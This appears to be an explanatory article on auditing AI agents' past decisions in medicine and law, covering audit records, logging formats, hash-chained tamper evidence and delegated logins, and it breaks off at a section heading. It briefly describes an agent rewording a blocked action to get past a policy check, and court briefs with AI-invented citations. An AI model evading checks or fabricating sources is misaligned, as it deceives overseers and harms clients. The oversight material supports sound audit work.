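# Auditing an AI agent's past decisions in medicine and law: what it requires and where it falls short

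## What is a post-hoc audit of an agent's decision, and what must it establish?

A post-hoc audit examines a decision after it has taken effect. The auditor tries to establish what happened, whether the decision was right and permitted, and who is responsible for it. Hospitals and courts have long examined human decisions in this way. AI agents' decisions now need the same examination, because agents renew prescriptions, draft court filings and do other work in which an error can injure a patient or lose a case.

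### Agents and the records they leave

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing or summarising. A chatbot typically passes a question to such a model and returns the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines an agent in its glossary as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight.

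The model inside an agent only produces text. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, uses the word "harness" for the software around the model, which assembles the information the model receives, runs the tools, manages permissions and keeps the log. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to do something such as search a database or send an order, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. A chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, whereas Kantor points out that an agent's output may come from hundreds or thousands of runs whose content the user often never sees. For that reason, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that clinical evaluation, which used to centre on a single output, has to cover the whole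 path of decisions and actions. An auditor also cannot assume that a person was watching. Ardic (2026), in a short review of clinical agents, treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment and not as a capability of the agent.

The audit record is everything about a decision that someone preserved and an auditor can later inspect, such as the model version used and the approvals behind its deployment. The trace is the part of that record that shows, in order, the inputs, tool calls, results, actions and any reasoning text. The reasoning text, called the chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before or alongside its answer. It can indicate how the model reached a decision, but whether it reflects what actually produced the decision (its faithfulness) is a separate question.

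### An invented case: the lisinopril renewal

Consider an invented case. A patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks a clinic's agent to renew the prescription. Since the last renewal another clinic has prescribed spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the body hold on to potassium. Together the two drugs can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level, a condition called hyperkalaemia. The agent renews the lisinopril anyway, in six steps:

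1. It confirms the patient's identity.
2. It fetches the medication list.
3. It checks for drug interactions.
4. It questions the patient.
5. It decides whether to renew.
6. It sends the order.

The patient is fictional, but the risk is documented in the lisinopril label on DrugCentral, an online drug database. According to the label, spironolactone and similar diuretics can increase the risk of hyperkalaemia, and a prescriber who needs both drugs should monitor the patient's potassium frequently. As a sense of the background risk, the trial figures on DrugCentral show that potassium rose above 5.7 mEq/L in 2.2% of lisinopril patients with hypertension and 4.8% of those with heart failure. The label does not forbid the combination, which will matter when the auditor judges the decision.

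The agent could have sent the same order for different reasons. The medication list may have lacked spironolactone because the other clinic's records never reached it. The interaction check may have returned a warning that the agent passed over. Or the patient may have mentioned a new water pill, and the agent failed to connect it with the lisinopril. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three types. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and the surrounding code. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information of the particular run, such as an incomplete medication list. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from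 the other factors. An auditor who stops at "the agent overlooked the warning" has therefore probably stopped too early, since the surrounding code may have cut the warning off before the model received it.

The fifth step, deciding, is harder to audit than the others because it happens inside the model. Every other step involves something outside the model, such as a database, the patient or the pharmacy, and can leave a record there. Usually the only direct evidence of the deciding step is whatever reasoning text the model wrote.

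### How an audit differs from testing and monitoring

Developers test an agent before deployment to learn how it is likely to behave. Monitoring takes place while the agent runs, when somebody can still intervene. A post-hoc audit starts from a finished act. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that audit agents, separate these situations by the evidence available in each:

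- Before a run there is only the declared configuration. An auditor could see that the renewal agent has permission to send orders without a pharmacist's approval, but nothing about this patient.
- During a run the auditor sees a growing part of the trace and not the outcome. A monitor might notice an interaction warning come back and have to guess whether the agent will heed it, without raising too many false alarms.
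- After the run the complete trace is available, and the auditor can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and through what kind of fault. By then the order has gone out.

Finding the faulty step is hard even with the whole trace. On 126 failed runs in which people had marked that step, the best method Zhao and colleagues tested ranked it first 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. Zhao and colleagues also note that a poor result can come from either a thin record or a weak method, and an auditor cannot tell which from the result alone.

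An audit also checks more than the outcome. The renewal may have been a mistake even if the patient's potassium happens to stay normal.

Auditing one decision also differs from auditing many. Fields such as aviation and healthcare do both, as Ezell and colleagues note, using the same incident reports for individual case reviews and aggregate analysis. A hospital that samples ten thousand renewals can estimate how often its agent misses a drug interaction, but it can't learn from that rate why this patient's order went out. Even a careful reconstruction of one renewal can't provide an error rate. Statistical analysis also works only when errors are common enough to count, so a rare and grave error calls for close study of the single case.

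In practice, each kind of audit can lead to the other. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. Its safety office notices a cluster of cases with late follow-up on abnormal test results, many of them involving the assistant. The reviewers then need to know which version was active at each visit, how its settings had changed, and how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with minimal edits. Here a pattern prompts a review of the cases, which may reveal a fault that affects every patient. An audit of the single lisinopril renewal could also lead to a wider one. If the cause turns out to be a badly worded standing instruction, the clinic has to look at its other renewals too.

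### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system meets it when an auditor can tell whether it followed its policies and who is responsible for any breach. A system is auditable if it creates and keeps records reliable enough for an auditor to reach those conclusions, and lets the auditor see them. Auditing means working out what the system did, comparing that with its policies and deciding who was responsible.

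In the renewal example, a clinic may keep an excellent record that nobody ever reads. Its agent is auditable, but no audit has taken place. Another clinic may investigate energetically but have only the pharmacy's copy of the order to examine. It is auditing an agent that isn't auditable, and the audit will probably end without accountability. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

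There is wide agreement on what auditability means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, lists it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents and defines it as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after execution. Definitions of accountability differ. Ojewale and colleagues hold that it also requires the possibility of consequences and a body that can question the responsible actors, such as an internal review, a regulator or a court. This is closer to what a patient or a client would mean by accountability. An audit can supply findings to such a body but cannot replace it.

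### The five questions

Nian and colleagues derive the requirements of an audit from the form of its verdict, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Each symbol stands for the answer to one question.

| Question | Symbol | In the renewal case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | s, the action | The agent sent an order for lisinopril, at a certain dose and time |
| In what context? | c, the circumstances of the run | The list it fetched, any warning it received, the patient's answers, any approval |
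| Did it comply with policy? | ν, either "comply" or "violate" | For example, with a clinic rule that an interaction check must precede every renewal |
| Who was responsible? | r, a component or a chain of them | The ordering tool, the agent, any approving clinician, the clinic that authorised the agent |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | σ, the protection on the record | Whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed |

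If any answer is missing, the verdict is either incomplete or untrustworthy. Suppose the log shows that the agent ran an interaction check but omits which drugs it submitted. The auditor then cannot reconstruct the check or tell whether it included spironolactone.

A gap in the context can be harder to notice, because the recorded actions may look complete. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or tried to get around the rule. A renewal that went through on the second try would pose the same problem.

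Determining compliance requires both of these answers and a record of the facts to which the rule refers. If a clinic requires a pharmacist's approval for a renewal but the log does not record approvals, the auditor cannot determine whether that renewal complied with the rule, however long the log is.

Establishing responsibility requires separate evidence. An auditor may prove that the renewal broke a rule without knowing whom to hold accountable or what to repair, if the record identifies only the tool that transmitted the order. The agent may have delegated the interaction check to a second agent, which may have called an outside vendor's service. Hospital errors can have similarly long chains of causes. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name.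 A traditional review might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The investigators found 17 distinct errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number.

Everything else an audit must establish depends on the integrity of the evidence. If someone could have rewritten the log after the complaint arrived, the auditor may have no reason to believe its account of the renewal, even if that account is complete.

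Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their list of five is complete. They argue, reasonably but informally, that other candidates either fall under one of the five, as timeliness falls under compliance, or constrain how one collects evidence, as privacy does. They also have not yet demonstrated a full audit, with all five answers, on a single deployed system. The list is best read as a set of conditions that an audit can fail, and the examples show that it can fail each one separately.

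### Compliance and sound judgement

The policies in this framework are structural rules, which a machine can check against the record, such as "This tool requires prior user approval." Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on meaning or context as an open problem, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

Audits in medicine and law must establish more than this. The renewal agent could confirm the patient's identity, run the required check on an outdated list, ask every scripted question and send a correctly formatted order. It would have complied with every rule, and the patient would still be taking two drugs that call for potassium tests nobody had ordered. The label permits the combination with monitoring, so even an agent that knew about the spironolactone might have been right to renew if it also arranged a blood test or referred the patient to a physician.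 Judging whether the agent chose well takes someone who can say what a competent prescriber would have done with the information available at the time. Similarly, a legal brief can meet the deadline, respect the page limit and cite only real cases, and still leave out the client's best argument.

An audit in medicine or law has to determine both whether the agent complied with the rules and whether its judgement was good. Either can be true without the other. For example, an agent that skipped the identity check and happened to have the right patient broke a rule but may still have made a good decision.

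Both professions already review past decisions. Hospitals hold case reviews among colleagues, and since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after events such as surgery on the wrong site. A team reconstructs the event from records and interviews, then looks for the underlying conditions that made the error likely. According to IHI's *Patient Safety 104*, a training summary, the method is not appropriate for negligence or wilful harm. PSNet reports that it often fails to produce lasting changes. In law, a losing party can appeal, a firm can review the file, and a disciplinary body can sanction the lawyer. Hospital investigators can ask the people involved what they saw and thought, which an appeal court mostly cannot do. An agent questioned afterwards produces new text, which may not match what drove the decision. The auditor of the renewal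 is therefore closer to an appeal court than to a hospital investigator, and has to work mainly from what the clinic recorded while the agent ran.

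## Which records are needed to reconstruct a decision?

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked enough and could not explain how the citations got there. She denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but it did not determine where the citations came from.

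The court could do all this without knowing where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It had taken the same view in March 2026 in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. The Nebraska Supreme Court's opinion in that case contains a chart of 20 cases, statutes and court rules that one brief had invented, misquoted or otherwise cited wrongly. The lawyer blamed a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up of drafts, and he too denied using AI. The court wrote that its analysis was the same either way. According to *When AI lies*, an article by the compliance-training company VinciWorks, the lawyer later admitted using generative AI, and the court suspended him indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued.

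A lawyer's denial is therefore weak evidence of where a passage came from, although one false denial does not show that others are false. Courts often have little other evidence. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists the AI tool in some entries only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In one of these, an Australian appeal from 2023, the court could say only that a man without a lawyer may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

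To prevent another false citation, a law firm needs to know where the last ones came from. It needs a check on AI drafts if a language model invented the cases, but it has to search its other filings if somebody copied them from an old brief. A saved history of the drafts, the research searches and any text sent to an AI tool would probably have shown which happened.

In the lisinopril renewal, whether the agent made an error of judgement also depends on where the error originated. A correctly formatted lisinopril order does not show whether the agent had information about the spironolactone, whereas a court can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist.

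### The fields an auditor needs

An auditor of the renewal would need at least the following:

| Record | Question it answers | In the renewal case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which model produced the output? | The exact release that the vendor was serving that day |
| System instructions | What standing instructions did the model have? | Whether they required the agent to stop at an interaction warning |
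| Settings | Which options shaped the output? | How much randomness the clinic allowed, and which tools it had switched on |
| Full input | What did the model receive? | The patient's messages and whatever the harness added or cut |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood then | What information was available? | The medication list at the time of the renewal |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the agent request, and what came back? | The drugs it submitted to the interaction check, and the full response |
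| Failed attempts and retries | Did the agent get there on the first try? | Any earlier order that the system rejected |
| Rule in force | Which standard applied? | That day's version of the clinic's renewal policy |
| Identity and permissions | Who acted, for whom, and with what authority? | The agent's own identifier, the clinician it acted for, and its right to send orders |
| Human review | What did the reviewer see, change and approve, and for how long? | Whether the approving pharmacist's screen showed the spironolactone |
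| Final action | What took effect? | The order as the pharmacy received it |

Some of these records are easy to get wrong. For example, a clinic might save only a link to the medication list. If the other clinic's records arrived the day after the renewal, the auditor could open a list that includes spironolactone and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The clinic has to keep either a copy of the list the agent used or a version number that can be used to retrieve it. The same problem arises when a legal agent retrieves a court decision, since a higher court may have reversed the decision by the time anyone reviews the brief.

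The full input also includes information beyond the patient's request, such as a medication list. The harness may shorten a long list before the model receives it. If the clinic saves only the original list, the record will include a drug that was not in the model's input.

Failed attempts are among the records that agent software most often omits. Nian and colleagues report that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as identifiable phases. They also point out that without these records, an auditor cannot tell whether a retry never happened or happened but wasn't logged. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may resolve this, although Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem. Similarly, a law firm with no log of AI use for a brief can't infer that nobody used AI, unless it logs all such use.

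The record of human review needs to show what the reviewer saw, how long they spent and what they changed, as well as who approved the decision. If the pharmacist's screen displayed the lisinopril and the dose but not the rest of the medication list, the approval is no evidence that the pharmacist considered the interaction. Even with the full list on screen, a pharmacist who approved the order after three seconds is unlikely to have read it if it was long. If the pharmacist changed the dose, the auditor needs both versions to separate the agent's decision from the pharmacist's.

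Even with all of these fields recorded, an auditor still has to infer some things. Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. An auditor may see that the agent fetched the medication list and later decided to renew, but still have to work out whether the list affected the decision.

### The history behind the agent

Several of these fields, such as the version and settings, describe the agent at the time of the decision. An auditor also needs earlier records to learn how the agent came to be that way. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail covering a language model's full lifecycle, from the choice of training data through selection, adaptation and testing to deployment and monitoring. The trail records technical events and people's decisions about the model, such as approvals and waivers, with the reasons for those decisions.

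In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. As with the note-drafting assistant, the investigators need to know which version and settings were active, but also who had approved them and whether engineers had applied any emergency fixes. Ojewale and colleagues observe that many organisations have this information only in scattered places such as configuration files and email threads. They recommend keeping numbered versions of prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed each one and when. They also wrote a small software library to show that developers can add such records to common workflows with modest effort.

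A clinic can't build the whole trail alone, because the vendor trained the model. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the trail to work across organisations even when each has only part of the information. The clinic would record the model's exact name and version, how it obtained the model, and any restrictions on its use. The vendor would keep the training records.

Nian and colleagues identify a limit of this design for auditing agents. It records events such as the start of a round of training and the completion of a deployment, but not the tool calls, retries and delegations of a single run. In the renewal case, such a trail might show that the clinic had shortened the agent's standing instructions two weeks earlier and deleted a sentence about diuretics. Only the trace of the run could show whether the interaction check returned a warning for this patient. The auditor needs both records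 and must match them by version number. If the trace identifies the software only as "renewal agent", the auditor cannot tell which entries in the trail apply to that run.

### Coverage and fidelity

A log can contain an entry for everything an agent did and still be of little use. Nian and colleagues capture this with two measures:

- Action coverage is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all. These actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and delegations.
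- Record fidelity is the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action.

Suppose the renewal involved four tool calls (an identity lookup, a request for the medication list, an interaction check and the order), and an auditor needs four fields for each. The log has a line for every call, so action coverage is 4/4, or 100%. The entries for the identity lookup and the order are complete. The medication list entry gives the time, the patient and the database, but not the list returned, so its fidelity is 3/4. The interaction check entry gives the time and the words "interaction check passed", but not the drugs the agent submitted or the version of the interaction database, so its fidelity is 2/4. Average fidelity across the four calls is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or about 81%.

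A clinic might be content with 81%. But the missing fields are the ones on which this case turns, because the words "interaction check passed" are consistent with several different histories:

- The medication list lacked spironolactone, because the other clinic's records never arrived.
- The list included spironolactone, but the agent left it out of the check.
- The check received both drugs, but the interaction database did not flag the pair.
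- The check failed with an error, and the surrounding code recorded a pass by default.

The first history would require better data exchange between clinics, the second a change to the agent, the third a change to the database and the fourth a repair to the code. The auditor cannot tell from the log which one happened, or even whether spironolactone was ever visible to the agent. To make that possible, the clinic would have had to keep the list that came back, the drugs that went into the check and the raw response.

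Recording these details need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, and they have not tested it in a hospital, but the delay is small enough that speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Privacy is a more serious one, because a record of every argument and output in a clinic would contain a great deal of medical information.

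### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues add a third verdict, written ⊥, to compliance and violation. It applies when nobody can tell from the record whether a rule was followed, and they prove a proposition about when this happens.

A machine can check whether an agent followed a rule only if the log contains the fields needed to decide this. If any of those fields is missing from the entries for every step that could help decide it, the check can't give an answer.

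Suppose the clinic in the renewal case requires the interaction check to cover every drug on the patient's current list. In one renewal the agent submits both drugs, and in another it submits only lisinopril, which breaks the rule. If the log doesn't record which drugs were submitted, the two renewals can leave identical entries, and no analysis of the log alone could then show which one complied.

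Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, but it has large practical consequences because the gap lies in the design of the log. Every rule that depends on the submitted drugs is undecidable for every patient, and logging more renewals in the same way doesn't help. An auditor can still use the log to decide other rules. For example, "An interaction check must precede every order" requires only the sequence of events, which the log contains. A clinic that tests its log against this easier rule could trust the log too much.

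The proposition applies to whatever record the auditor has, so a second source can sometimes make it possible to reconstruct a decision. If the company that runs the interaction check keeps its own log of submitted drugs, the auditor can combine that log with the existing record. This requires the company's cooperation and a reliable way to match the entries. Nian and colleagues list combining partial records from several organisations as an unsolved problem.

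People can feel pressure to fill such a gap with a guess. After *State v. Smith*, the company Axis Intelligence added the case to its public tracker of AI incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved. newswire.nz, which produced the article that Newsroom America carried, found that this contradicted the tracker's own criteria, which exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. The entry also accurately reported the lawyer's denial. On the evidence before the court, the origin should have been listed as "undecided", and an audit report needs to allow for that answer too.

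Nobody can add a missing field to the log afterwards, so before the agent goes into use, a clinic has to list the facts needed to tell whether each rule was followed and check that the log captures them. For the rule about covering every drug, the log needs to include the medication list and the submitted drugs.

Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Even after a log has disappeared, someone who holds the key can estimate which of several agents wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the short units of text that a model processes. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method works only if somebody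 set it up before the agents wrote anything. It might help identify which agent wrote a paragraph in a legal brief, but it could not recover missing information such as a medication list.

### Reasoning text that the vendor does not return

An auditor would also want the agent's chain of thought, but a hospital or law firm that buys access to a model can save only what the vendor sends back, which often doesn't include the raw text. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI and Google returned no reasoning text at all unless the customer requested a summary. What a vendor returns can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic had returned the reasoning itself with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May.

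The clinic should therefore record whether the reasoning text is raw or a summary, or that the vendor returned none. An auditor who mistakes a summary for the full text could draw the wrong conclusion from an omission. Suppose the saved text for the renewal reads, "Checked interactions, no concerns." A short summary could read this way whether the model considered the patient's new water pill at length and dismissed it or never considered it.

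It also helps to keep a dated copy of the vendor's documentation, because without one an auditor two years later may not know what the vendor was returning at the time. Ansari (2026) kept such a copy when classifying 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use in *Beyond Training*, and a clinic could do the same with little effort. One of the 20 mechanisms is chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a given kind of behaviour from the reasoning text. On a four-level scale of readiness for use, a second rater placed this mechanism one level lower than Ansari did.

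A hospital or firm that needs the raw text could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and save everything the model writes. But it would have to operate the model itself and could choose only from models whose weights are available.

An auditor can still answer many compliance questions without the raw text of the agent's reasoning. Nian and colleagues define the actions worth recording as external ones, such as tool calls and approvals, and do not ask for a record of everything inside the model. For example, an auditor can check the tool call record to see whether the interaction check covered spironolactone. It is harder to establish why the agent renewed the prescription after a warning, and the tool calls and their results are then the best evidence available.

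### Agents that act under a clinician's login

An agent needs an account to open a patient's record or send an order. The hospital can give it its own account, called a service account, or let it act under the identity of a doctor or nurse. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses Imprivata's survey of 250 leaders at US healthcare organisations. Imprivata sells identity and access software. In clinical workflows, 35% of the organisations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% used a mixture of delegated identities and service accounts, and 16% used only service accounts.

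These figures suggest that agents often work under a clinician's name, but they call for some caution. Imprivata has a product to sell, and Brinsa notes that Imprivata's description of the survey omits the response rate and the questionnaire. Only 28% of the organisations had agents in production, so some of the answers probably describe pilots or plans. The figures also do not show how many hospitals separately record which actions came from an agent.

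If the hospital recorded only a doctor's login for the lisinopril order, the log would show that the doctor sent it. The auditor could not tell whether she wrote the order, approved the agent's draft or knew nothing about it. Forty orders in a minute might suggest software, but a single renewal would look like any other. The doctor could then take the blame for a decision she never made, and the hospital might not discover that its agent had a fault.

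Account records can point an auditor to the wrong person, as in a 2024 incident at an Ontario hospital that Brinsa recounts. An AI note-taker joined a virtual meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary and transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Nobody had broken in, and the invitation and account were valid, so an auditor who relied on those two records alone would have started with a doctor who was not at the meeting.

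To avoid this confusion, the record should name both the agent and the person whose authority it used, and preserve the permissions that applied at the time. It should specify which actions were permitted because, as Brinsa points out, permission to prepare a request for an insurer's approval is different from permission to submit it. For the renewal, the auditor would want to know whether the doctor had authorised the agent to send orders or only to draft them.

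Recording the whole chain is harder when agents delegate to one another. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis records the component that made the call and some context about the session, but not the full series of delegations behind the call. Agents deployed without approval may leave no record at all. In Imprivata's survey, 72% of respondents said that people in their organisation deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally.

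### Draft logging formats

A shared log format would let an auditor read the logs of agents from different vendors without learning a new structure each time. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in an Internet-Draft through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An Internet-Draft is a working document that can be revised or replaced at any time, not an IETF standard. The version of August 19, 2026 expires on February 19, 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

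Each entry in the proposed log has 12 mandatory fields and 15 optional ones. The mandatory fields include the time, the agent's identifier and software version, the type and details of the action, and its outcome, which can be success, failure, timeout, denial, or escalation to a person or a more senior agent. Other mandatory fields link each entry to the one before, which helps to reveal later tampering.

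The format would close some of the gaps in the renewal log. The agent must have its own identifier, so a clinician's name could not stand in for it. The format also provides for logging denials, with optional reason codes, so an auditor could see a rejected first attempt. Each entry must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif added this requirement because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check happened beforehand. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

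But a log could follow the format and still fail to settle the renewal case. The language model's name and the record of human intervention are both optional. The intervention record holds the operator's identifier, the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken, but not what the operator saw or how long the review lasted. The format has no field, mandatory or optional, for the system instructions, the model's settings or the version of the rule in force, although a clinic could add these to the details of each action.

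The larger difficulty is that the format keeps raw personal data out of the log to protect privacy. It offers optional hashes of the input and output instead. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If the clinic has kept the medication list elsewhere, the hash can confirm that it is the list the agent received, but the hash cannot recover a list that the clinic did not keep. An auditor could hash two candidate lists, one with spironolactone and one without, and check whether either code matches the one in the log. This would work only if the candidate matched the original exactly, including the spacing.

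A clinic that adopts such a format therefore needs to store the material that was hashed somewhere else, probably in the patient's medical record. A long medical history or a set of court documents could also easily be too large for an entry, because the draft recommends that entries stay below 64 kilobytes and requires checking software to reject any above 256 kilobytes.

Nian and colleagues propose a simpler aid, the Auditability Card, which a developer would publish with an agent. The card covers which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the record, and what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they report that it has no built-in recovery for missing logs and depends on outside evidence. A hospital or law firm could ask a vendor the same questions before buying an agent, while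 it can still request any fields missing from the record.

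## Can the auditor trust the record and re-run the decision?

Even if the clinic kept every field an auditor could want about the lisinopril renewal, the auditor has to find out whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed. The clinic runs the computer that stores the record, and it has a reason to change the record once a patient complains. The auditor may also want to replay the decision, which means running the agent again on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision.

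### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3. Each level leaves something that a person with full access to the clinic's systems could still do:

| Level | Protection | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary database table | Change "warning" to "no warning" without leaving a sign |
| 1: append-only | The software refuses to delete or reorder entries | Bypass the software and edit an entry, since no code ties the entries together |
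| 2: hash-chained | Each entry has a hash that also depends on the entry before it | Edit an entry and recompute every later hash |
| 3: signed | A secret key adds a digital signature, which outsiders can check with a matching public key | Edit the log and sign it again, if the clinic holds the secret key |

Protection against tampering is rare. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to agent safety, monitoring and auditing, and found only two with records that reveal tampering.

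### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the software computes the hash, or code, for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The renewal might produce the three entries below. The codes are invented and have only four characters. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces codes with 64.

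| Entry | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Medication list returned: lisinopril, spironolactone | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) = 4f1a |
| e₂ | Interaction check returned: warning | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) = 9c07 |
| e₃ | Order sent: lisinopril | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) = d352 |

After the complaint, someone changes "warning" in the second entry to "no warning". An auditor who recomputes the code for that entry now gets 61be, which does not match the 9c07 in the log. The forger can replace 9c07 with 61be, but the third code depends on the second, so the auditor then gets 08f4 for the third entry instead of d352. If the forger replaces that code too, all three codes match the altered text and the log looks sound.

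The forged log ends in 08f4, and the original ended in d352. Anyone outside the clinic who received d352 on the day of the renewal can prove that the log has changed. They need only that one code because it depends on every earlier entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents with a log of this kind, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the newest code can expose a rewrite of the whole table. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an operator who runs its own append-only log is still a party the auditor has to trust. It lists timestamping services and public transparency logs among the possible outside anchors. The clinic would send them only the code, not the patient's data.

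The outside copy protects only entries made before it was deposited. If the clinic deposits the newest code at midnight, an insider can rewrite that day's entries until then. Similarly, Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log cannot certify that nobody altered it beforehand.

A signature made at the time is more useful because it lets an outsider check who vouched for the log without relying on the clinic's software. But it does not replace the outside copy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm signs and chains its agent's log but no outside party holds a hash, which Zhao lists as a gap for the firm to close.

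Signing and chaining records adds little delay. Aegis produces such records at level 3, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including a network round trip and the policy check. The delay was at most about 23 milliseconds in 99% of calls.

Privacy law may require a clinic to delete old patient data, even when the log must not be altered. The system in *aiAuthZ* allows both by computing each hash from a digest of the content instead of the content itself, so the hash chain still verifies after the clinic erases the readable data. An auditor could then prove that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but could no longer read the medication list behind it.

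### What an intact chain does not prove

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including anything false. If the interaction check crashed and the harness recorded "no warning", the chain preserves that entry. The chain also doesn't show where the harness left something out, because the codes link only the entries that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident agent logs, states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

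To find a false or missing entry, an auditor needs a second record that the agent did not write. In Zhao's invented case, the firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment through a separate authorisation server. The agent's log records that a user confirmed one such email in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent, but the authorisation server's log contains no approval for it. An auditor with only the agent's log could have mistaken the confirmation for an approval, and hashing the log would not have prevented that mistake.

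For the renewal, the auditor could compare the agent's log with the pharmacy's list of orders received and with any log kept by the interaction service. The auditor has to look for entries missing from either side. An order that appears only in the pharmacy's list suggests an omission from the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log suggests a fabrication or a failed delivery. Some events, such as an answer the patient gave the agent by telephone, may have no second record.

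*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same idea to the exchange between the harness and the model. A separate process logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, chains the entries, and gets the newest one timestamped by a public service. A program then compares this ledger with the harness's own record. The comparison has to be automatic, because readers given the ledger answered questions about the run no better than readers without it. In the renewal, such a ledger could establish whether the word "spironolactone" was in the text that reached the model. It could not show whether the patient was taking the drug, because, as *Hearsay* notes, a ledger entry is evidence only of what was said.

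### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes no log survives, perhaps because someone pasted an agent's output into another system that kept only the text. Implicit execution tracing, the hidden pattern in word choice, can then help show which agent wrote which passage. In Nian and colleagues' tests, it also recovered most of the order in which the agents contributed, whether they worked in a chain, a star or a tree.

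But its agent-level attribution accuracy fell below 25% once the researchers removed all agent identifiers, and a method that unreliable cannot support a finding against anyone. The tests also covered only accidental damage. Nian and colleagues, who built the tool, leave open how well it would work if someone tried to erase the pattern.

Even perfect attribution would not replace a log, because it identifies who wrote a passage but not what information the writer had. Nian and colleagues therefore conclude that recovery can help assign responsibility, but cannot check compliance with a policy or repair a record that someone has altered.

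### Why the same model can answer differently

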